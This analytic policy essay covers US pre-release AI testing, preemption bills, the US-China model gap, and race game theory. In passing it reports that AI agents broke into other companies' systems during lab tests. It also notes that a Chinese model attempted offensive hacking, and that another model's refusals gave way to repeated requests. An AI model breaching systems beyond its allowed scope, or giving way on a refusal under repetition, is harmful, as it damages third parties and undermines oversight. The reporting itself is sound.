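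Policy changed less than tone did. The Trump administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute as CAISI, and observers expected it to concentrate on speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. The Action Plan had also called for more evaluations the year before.

The government said it changed course for security reasons. Officials wanted to know what a powerful model could do before it reached the market, and they worried most about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos had shown that a model that helps an agency find flaws in its own software could also help an attacker find them. In this case, fear of foreign adversaries led to more testing, because an adversary could use or steal an American model.

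Trump followed with an executive order in June. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order requires officials to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to the strongest models. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and promises to help rural hospitals, community banks, and others with AI security tools.

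The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release, and the fact sheet repeats that America must lead "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation". The competitiveness argument did not stop the government from testing models, but it seems to have helped keep the tests voluntary. A lab that fears losing customers to a rival can therefore decline a test when testing would be most useful.

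### A framework the public cannot read

In early August the White House briefed leading AI companies on the finished framework, which it does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing.

A developer can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit access even for the developer's own staff. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

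The Pentagon likewise gives itself thirty days to deploy a new model after its public release. If the reviewers shared their results with the Pentagon, it could finish much of its testing before that period began, and an earlier safety check would speed up military adoption. Nothing public indicates that the two processes are connected.

The security precautions soon seemed justified. During a test of an unreleased model, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breaches of other companies' systems that had occurred during their own tests. OpenAI's researchers traced their incident back only to early May, so it probably doesn't explain the agreements CAISI signed that month. But it strengthened the case for checking how labs use a model before they release it.

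Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, appear to be outside the framework. They include the strongest Chinese models, which worry US officials most. An American agency can't make a Chinese lab wait for a review, but it can test open weights after publication, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's. That limit applies whether the review of American models before release is voluntary or mandatory.

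Critics who disagreed about most other aspects of the framework all objected to its secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than Biden's. Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret* (2026) that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

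Some secrecy is reasonable. A lab could train its model to pass a published hacking test, and the details of a dangerous ability might help criminals. These are reasons to withhold test questions and results, but not to withhold which kinds of model the framework covers or what happens when one fails.

### Congress tries a trade

Later attempts to override state laws offered something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, it would require transparency from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers and have licensed independent organisations audit the developers'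 safety work. A safety group still thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft is a much better answer to the patchwork claim than the 2025 moratorium was, because it would give companies one set of rules and keep some protection for the public. It would also have CAISI compare other countries' AI standards and security practices with American ones, which could provide evidence of what rivals do in place of assertions.

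The draft's definition of adequate protection is weaker. Auditors would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model brings 100 units of benefit and 40 units of expected catastrophic harm, and a safeguard costing 1 unit would prevent 30 units of that harm. The model would pass without the safeguard because 100 is more than 40, although leaving it out would be absurd. It would be better to compare each safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents. A developer could also count "staying ahead of China" as a benefit, and a benefit that large and vague could outweigh almost any risk.

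The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a lab's safety plan would not have to cover a disaster caused by lawful military use of its model. If the contract also allows "any lawful use", the main safeguard would be the Pentagon's own checks, which are understaffed.

By September, senators were discussing a stronger proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Senate majority leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. The senators had not published a text, and the main dispute was over who would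 run the safety tests.

Cruz, a leading opponent of state regulation, had championed the ten-year moratorium only a year earlier. The bill may not become law, but he is now negotiating over a federal power that none of the three state laws grants.

### Security as a reason to regulate

Sitaraman and Pascal go further and argue that national security requires regulation. They accept that the United States needs to stay at the forefront of AI, but they object to relying on a few dominant companies that face no rules on market structure. They argue that such companies tend to suppress competitors and stop innovating, and that the state becomes dependent on them.

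Defenders of national champions often cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T and the source of many important inventions. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was heavily regulated. The law controlled its prices and imposed public duties on it, and the profits it earned under those rules paid for the laboratory. One case cannot show that regulation causes innovation, but it does show that the two are compatible.

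They also doubt that American companies always serve American interests. Many large technology firms sell in China, manufacture there or have tried to enter its market. Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. They warned in 2024 that a contractor might withhold a critical product over a policy difference with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a mild version of this. The Pentagon's response is hard to reconcile with the national champion argument, which depends on trusting such companies to act in the country's interest without supervision.

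Sitaraman and Pascal propose "public AI" (computing, data and models that the government owns and runs) and rules like those for public utilities. For example, a cloud company might have to serve competing AI developers on equal terms or stay out of model development. A duty to serve all customers equally would prevent a lab from refusing the Pentagon out of political dislike, but it needs careful drafting because a strict version could also force the lab to supply uses it considers unsafe.

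Public ownership at the frontier would be very expensive. The largest initiative Sitaraman and Pascal describe is an Energy Department programme for which the president requested $455 million. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, are about 2,000 times that. A public body that tests private models would cost far less and still give the government some of the independent judgement they want. They acknowledge that the government has itself abused surveillance powers, so it would also need independent oversight.

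The most serious reply is that badly made rules entrench the largest firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A rule that cost every developer $2 million a year would take 0.003% of a large lab's $70 billion revenue, but 4% of a smaller company's $50 million. The large lab might welcome the rule. Entrenching the largest firms would also hurt national competitiveness in the long run, because the company that overtakes today's leaders may still be small.

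Revenue thresholds solve much of this problem. Under the House draft, a frontier developer has at least $50 million in annual revenue and a large developer at least $500 million, and both categories require a model trained with an enormous amount of computing power. A small company below the thresholds could still build a dangerous model, but training at that scale is too expensive for most small companies.

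The August framework has no such obvious remedy, although it is voluntary and probably costs a small lab nothing directly. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and some companies do not know whether they may submit an open-weight model. Trahan, who also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work where the public can question it. Publishing the eligibility rules would be quicker than passing that bill and would delay no model, and small companies would at least know whether they can apply.

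## Whether safeguards cost a country its lead

American frontier models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, while the government's voluntary review of a new American model takes at most 30 days. The United States would lose its lead because of safeguards only if they slowed every new generation of models, or if the gap were much narrower than most measurements suggest.

### How far behind China is

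Some measures compare test scores directly. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3% for October.

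These numbers probably come from different tests, and the choice of test can greatly change the size of the gap, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%.

A lag in months is easier to interpret. It is the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the other country's best model today. CAISI estimated it using item response theory, a method from exam marking. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Fitting this curve to all the results puts every model on one scale. GPT-5.5's estimated ability was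 1,260 and V4 Pro's was 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model from eight months earlier.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included private tests that labs could not train for. *How far behind are open models?* describes the same pattern for open-weight models in general, which trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead, but Britain's AI Security Institute also found a lag of several months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

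Other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and EconoTimes in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

| Source | Models | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
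| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mostly everyday coding and agent tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General ability | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Progress across model releases | About 3 |

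All these lags are historical, and China could take longer to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated that it would take between 8 and 11 months from the release of Anthropic's Mythos. Measuring from release dates also leaves out part of the lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

China's AI models lag by roughly four to nine months, less for routine coding and more for hacking and unfamiliar puzzles. In September, the China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). By late November the gap was expected to widen, and Ahmed wrote that it could reach nine months (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

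### Adoption and military use

A country can have the best models and still use AI less than its rival. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organisations.

China is ahead on some measures of adoption. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a testimony to Congress, reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and American companies such as Airbnb use them. But downloads don't measure whether the models improve anyone's work, and American labs earn far more from their models. In robotics, American companies lead in self-driving cars, while China has the supply chains to build robots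 in large numbers. The Chinese firm Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Military use is harder to compare because so much of it is secret, but hacking tests offer a little public evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how models did when given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps and the best American models completed 28.5.

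The institutes tested the American models with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off. This undermines one version of the race-to-deploy argument, because a lab can stop ordinary customers from using a model to hack and still give a government the model's full abilities. The public safeguard therefore need not reduce the state's lead.

Better models do not guarantee a better-equipped army. A force with an older model and well-trained staff could be ahead of one whose newest model is not yet available on a classified network.

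### Chips, money and copying

The largest American advantage is in computing power. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. That averages more than $160 billion per company, about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

Chinese labs are short of chips as well as money, because American export controls prevent them from buying the best ones. China cannot easily make its own, since the controls also cover the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its factories have to use older equipment, which produces more defective chips and raises the cost of each usable one.

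Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. EconoTimes reports that limits on computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more, and that another Chinese lab, Z.ai, may have to postpone its next model from November to 2027.

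Chan, who supports selective controls, warns that the controls have also pushed China to build a chip industry that doesn't need American technology. Chinese firms supplied about 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023. So the controls may widen the gap at first but narrow it later.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, works in the other direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns to distil their models, and Anthropic attributed some to Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. It is uncertain how much this helped. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs have published real innovations of their own. Scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs had progressed faster than American ones on one index since autumn 2025.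 This could be a sign of distillation, but scaling01 acknowledges that it could equally be because following is easier than leading.

Two other causes are less one-sided and may favour China. Up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference have been Chinese, though many of them work in the United States. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American labs complain that they cannot get enough electricity for their data centres.

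Chan's list of weaknesses in America's position consists of energy, open-weight models and computing power for university research. Safety rules are not on it.

### What safeguards cost

Published estimates of compliance costs apply better to ordinary AI products than to frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system, worth €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9% of the price in total. That could matter to a small company selling recruitment software, but the estimate cannot be extrapolated to a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

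The computing cost of testing is small by that standard. AISI paid roughly $85 for each long attempt by an Anthropic model to break into AISI's simulated company network, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. Skilled testers are scarce and cost much more than the computing.

Reliable figures for how much of a lab's budget goes to safety are hard to find. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, though Fortune reported the next year that the team doing this research never received that much. Even if the team had received the full 20%, that figure would have been a poor measure of what safeguards cost, because research on controlling models can also make them more useful.

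Safeguards can also make a model less capable. Scaling01 estimated that Mythos would score 161 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5 would score 160. Fable 5 is probably a smaller version of Mythos with extra safety training. At Anthropic's recent rate of progress, a one-point gap represents about two weeks of development. But each score has a margin of error of several points, and some of the gap may come from Fable's size, so the safety training could have had no effect on capability.

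In a race, the most important drawback of safeguards is delay. The British and American institutes published their preliminary hacking tests of Kimi K3 one week after its release. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month to American releases. OpenAI took much longer with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and improvement. Part of that time went into making a better product, so safety work accounts for only some of the delay.

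The effect of a month of testing on a lead depends on whether other work has to stop. Suppose a lab is seven months ahead of its rival and releases a model every four months, and a new rule adds a month of testing to each release. If the lab develops the next model during testing, every release comes one month later than it would have, and the public lead falls to six months and stays there. If development has to wait, each cycle takes five months instead of four. The lab then loses about 2.4 months of progress a year, and its lead disappears in about three years.

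A lab can usually keep studying and building on a model while testing delays its release. Some delays may even hold back a rival, because a Chinese lab that depends on distillation cannot copy an American model until it can use that model.

A month of testing does slow a country down, but the effect is limited. Restrictions on Chinese computing could add six months or more to the time between Moonshot's major releases. A government that wanted to protect its lead would gain much more from enforcing those restrictions, or from stopping theft and distillation, than from dropping a test. Testing could do more harm to that lead if a regulator could hold up a model indefinitely, or if a rule stopped labs from training new models while they waited. A deadline for each review would remove much of this risk.

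### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

One Chinese lab has measured how much a safeguard reduced its model's capabilities. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

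Without the safeguard, Moonshot's new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over Kimi K3, which came out 99 days earlier. With it, the model gained 48 points, about five-sixths as much. If progress was steady over those 99 days, the safeguard set the model back by about 16 days, and only in the skill that Moonshot was trying to reduce. The model still ranked among the strongest open-weight models in general ability.

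Moonshot's safeguard required little sacrifice partly because it removed so little of the danger. A model that scores 81% may still be very useful to a criminal, and anyone who downloads the weights can train it further on the missing material. A stronger safeguard, such as keeping the weights private, would have meant giving up the free distribution that helps Chinese models spread.

The example also suggests that Chinese labs take some precautions, though their record is poor. The safeguards on Kimi K3, the earlier model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during the institutes' tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal.

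### Whether China is running the same race

Chinese developers face more compulsory checks before release than American ones do. Many public chatbots must pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 standard from the national cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, companies are to test a chatbot for this assessment on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must pass. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

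The assessment applies only to models released to the public, so a lab can train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment. But China's rules weaken the claim that any compulsory check before release is fatal to a country's AI industry. Chinese labs narrowed the gap in the first half of 2026 with these checks in place, and Chan attributes their remaining lag to chips and capital.

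China's official priorities also differ from those of the American labs. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than aim for AGI. Their "AI Plus" programme covers manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Chinese labs put unusual effort into efficiency, for example by designing models that use only part of their network for each word. An interview published by Harvard Kennedy School makes the same distinction, describing the spread of AI through the economy as the "end game".

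Others think the two countries are in a more conventional race. The economist Kenneth Rogoff describes it as an arms race in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026). An essay in American Affairs holds that Beijing's wish to lead in AI is "beyond dispute", even though Beijing measures success differently. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Chan himself compares China's drive for independence in chips to the Manhattan Project.

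China's conduct so far fits both readings, because a country short of chips has to care about efficiency whatever its ambitions. Kimi K3 is some evidence of ambition. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which made it by far the largest open-weight model at its release. A lab content with small, cheap systems would probably not build one that large. If China gets plenty of good chips and its labs use most of them for ever larger training runs, the case that it is racing for the most advanced systems will be much stronger.

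The two readings have different implications for American policy. If China's main strength is deploying AI, the United States could fall behind even while its labs lead, and weaker tests for frontier models would do little to help. Fixing the slow contracts and staff shortages that delay its own agencies would help more. If China is racing to build the most advanced systems, a lead in models matters more, and so does how much that lead is worth.

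### What being first is worth

Race models often include a large prize for whoever finishes first. The economist Jason Furman doubts that AI has a finish line. Interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. Most people, unlike racing drivers, don't care about the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour. Users can also switch chatbots easily, whereas someone who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed. So the leading lab may not keep its customers for long.

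Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". The exception is serious because it covers some of the uses governments care about most. AISI sees a lead in hacking as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before everyone can get open-weight models with similar skills. Giving defenders early access makes good use of that time, and the model can still be tested before its wider release.

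A few months could matter far more if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Scaling01 argues that the gap matters because it affects "who controls the future", and estimates that the length of software task the best models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, models with a seven-month lead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as their rivals can, and a one-month delay reduces the length they can handle at a given time by a factor of about 1.2. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to one month, a seven-month lead would mean handling tasks 128 times as long, and a one-month delay would halve the length.

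Furman's view fits present conditions better. Rivals have copied or matched each American advance within months, and an article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead can speed up competitors because knowledge of how to build AI leaks easily. That pattern might not hold during an intelligence explosion. A leader could keep its best model secret and use it only for research, leaving rivals nothing to distil. Leads have compounded slowly so far, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

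Dropping tests before public release would do little to speed up AI self-improvement, which would happen inside the lab, where a model can work for weeks before any customer sees it. Internal safeguards could slow it, such as limits on what researchers' AI agents may do unsupervised, or a pause after a model behaves dangerously. The delay could be decisive if a rival were only weeks behind, but these safeguards would also be the most likely to prevent a loss of control.

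Rogoff argues for caution because governments can correct excessive rules later but may be unable to undo the results of rushing. This is right for most rules that delay a product by a month. It is less persuasive if a rival's AI can improve itself, because a state that lost to that rival might never get the chance to correct its mistake either. Security for model weights is the easiest internal safeguard to defend, whether a government favors caution or speed. It may slow researchers down, but without it a rival could steal the model and end the lead in a day.

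## What formal models of a race predict

A lead in AI makes a country safer only if the country uses it to be careful. Supporters of racing expect a leader to use the extra time for safety work, while critics expect competition to use up that time. Game theorists have modelled both expectations by having each competitor choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. These models can show when cutting safeguards is the rational choice, but the modeller has to assume how dangerous AI is.

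### How large a lead has to be

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

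Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses the level at which these two payoffs are equal:

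s − Δ = s × (1 − e), which gives **s = Δ ÷ e**

When the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

This is good formal support for the claim that a large lead makes AI safer. But the lead in the equation, Δ, is a lead in capability. Weaker precautions raise a team's score but do not change Δ, so cutting safety tests cannot give a country the kind of lead that would leave it room to run them. Measures that slow a rival, such as chip controls or better protection of model weights, do increase Δ.

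Enmity (e) matters as much as the lead. An official who believes that "the free world's very survival" depends on winning is in effect claiming that e is close to 1. In this model, that belief alone makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe someone who prefers a disaster to a rival's victory.

### More rivals, and knowing how close they are

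The size of the lead is partly luck. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill decides the race more than corner-cutting does. They then compare what happens when teams know different amounts about each other. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
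|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. Halving it to 0.5 cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

In the model, giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose one level of safety for all the races it might be in, whereas a leader that knows a rival is right behind it will drop most of its precautions. But more information can also reduce the risk: with two teams and both μ and e at 0.3, disaster is less likely when capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (85%).

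*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason why the number of competitors matters. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

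A rival's decision to race is weak evidence that the race is worth running. If China and the United States each treat the other's investment as proof of how valuable winning would be, both could be wrong.

### When the best team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, any lead in score guarantees victory. Real races are less predictable, because a well-funded lab can pick the wrong research direction and a weaker one can get lucky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) varies how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves the chance of winning by more.

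How decisive a race is also affects whether public information about capabilities makes it safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drop their precautions. The race in Armstrong's model is as decisive as possible, which makes closely matched states especially reckless. In less decisive races, the reduction in competition usually outweighs the loss of precautions, making public information safer than private information.

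The AI race looks only moderately decisive now, because rivals have matched each American advance within months. AI that rapidly improved itself could make the race much more decisive, and Armstrong's equation would then describe it better.

Armstrong also assumes, too optimistically, that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it doesn't matter how careless the losers are. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft of the same work, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losers' systems contribute to the danger too. The more they contribute, the riskier the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and every team has a reason to leave safety precautions to others.

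### A laggard with something to gamble

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states over multiple periods. In each period, a state may learn more about a risky technology. It can then deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which in this model is always less than 1.

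A clear lead makes this race safer than a close one if enmity is moderate, or if the trailing state is too weak to win even by cutting corners, because that state then avoids cutting corners unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the risk falls if it catches up.

China has capable labs and is only a few months behind the United States. Keeping it slightly behind would be safer than parity only if its leaders believe they could tolerate an American victory. An American government that wants the benefits of a lead therefore has a practical reason not to describe that lead as a means of domination.

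Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to use a technology they had been avoiding. These figures are for the least risky stable outcome, so real states might do worse.

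This is a reason to judge a safeguard by how people behave once they have it, but it is a poor argument for removing safeguards in general, because past a certain level of safety every further improvement reduces total risk. In the example, making the most powerful version extremely safe also makes the whole race safe.

### When slowing down pays

In the models discussed so far, competitors cannot respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can respond to the other. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a racing firm. This knowledge sets a safety threshold, and there is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below it. Above the threshold, a disaster that would end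 both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood at any moment can rise the further the leading firm's capability is above the threshold.

The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes an industry whose firms are racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

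| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing, but no permanent slowdown |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both slow down. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows alone also loses ground to its rival.

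In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level, with safety up to date, would each earn 0.400 per unit of initial profit by keeping pace with safety and 0.345 by racing, so both would prefer to slow down together. But a firm with a small lead that briefly slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, so it would rather race as well.

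The claim that a rival will race whatever we do can therefore be self-fulfilling. Each firm races because it expects the other to, and would not need to if it expected restraint. In this middle range, evidence about the rival's intentions is more useful than a faster product.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can race unnoticed and keep the lead it has built by the time they respond. At some levels of hazard, firms hold back only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten it. Their conclusion differs from Armstrong's warning about information because competitors in their model can react over time, so knowing what a rival is doing also helps them cooperate. Armstrong's teams can't reward or punish rivals for what they learn.

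A military that conceals its best models, perhaps for sound reasons, lengthens the delay and makes a mutual slowdown harder to maintain. But governments should care about more than profit. The firms in the model count only the earnings they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else, and think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

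### Three labs and one shared hazard

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, gives a speed in months for three frontier labs. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

In this model, each of three labs uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Faster capability research shortens the takeoff period, but the lab then reaches each dangerous level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

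A lab that survives is worth B even if it loses the race. The winner also gets a prize worth 3B, which is half of the industry's total value of 6B. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

Each lab then has to decide whether to delay another month. Gan measures the benefit by how much the month lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A month's delay loses a lab 0.25% of its value because the money comes later and another 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls, for a total of 2.75%. The delay protects all three labs, but each lab counts only its own protection, a third of the total. It therefore waits only if the month lowers the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

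For N labs, the general formula is

**hurdle = N × d + k × (N − 1) × P**

where d is the monthly discount rate, k is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and P is the prize's share of the industry's value. With d at 0.25%, k at 7.5% and P at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%.

Under a common rule that limits all the labs at once, no lab falls behind by waiting, and the calculation includes the protection for all three. The only remaining cost is the 0.25% lost because income arrives later. A month's delay that lowers the hazard by 1% is therefore worthwhile under the common rule, though every racing lab would reject it.

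| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the harm its own research adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early, but each lab counts only its own losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

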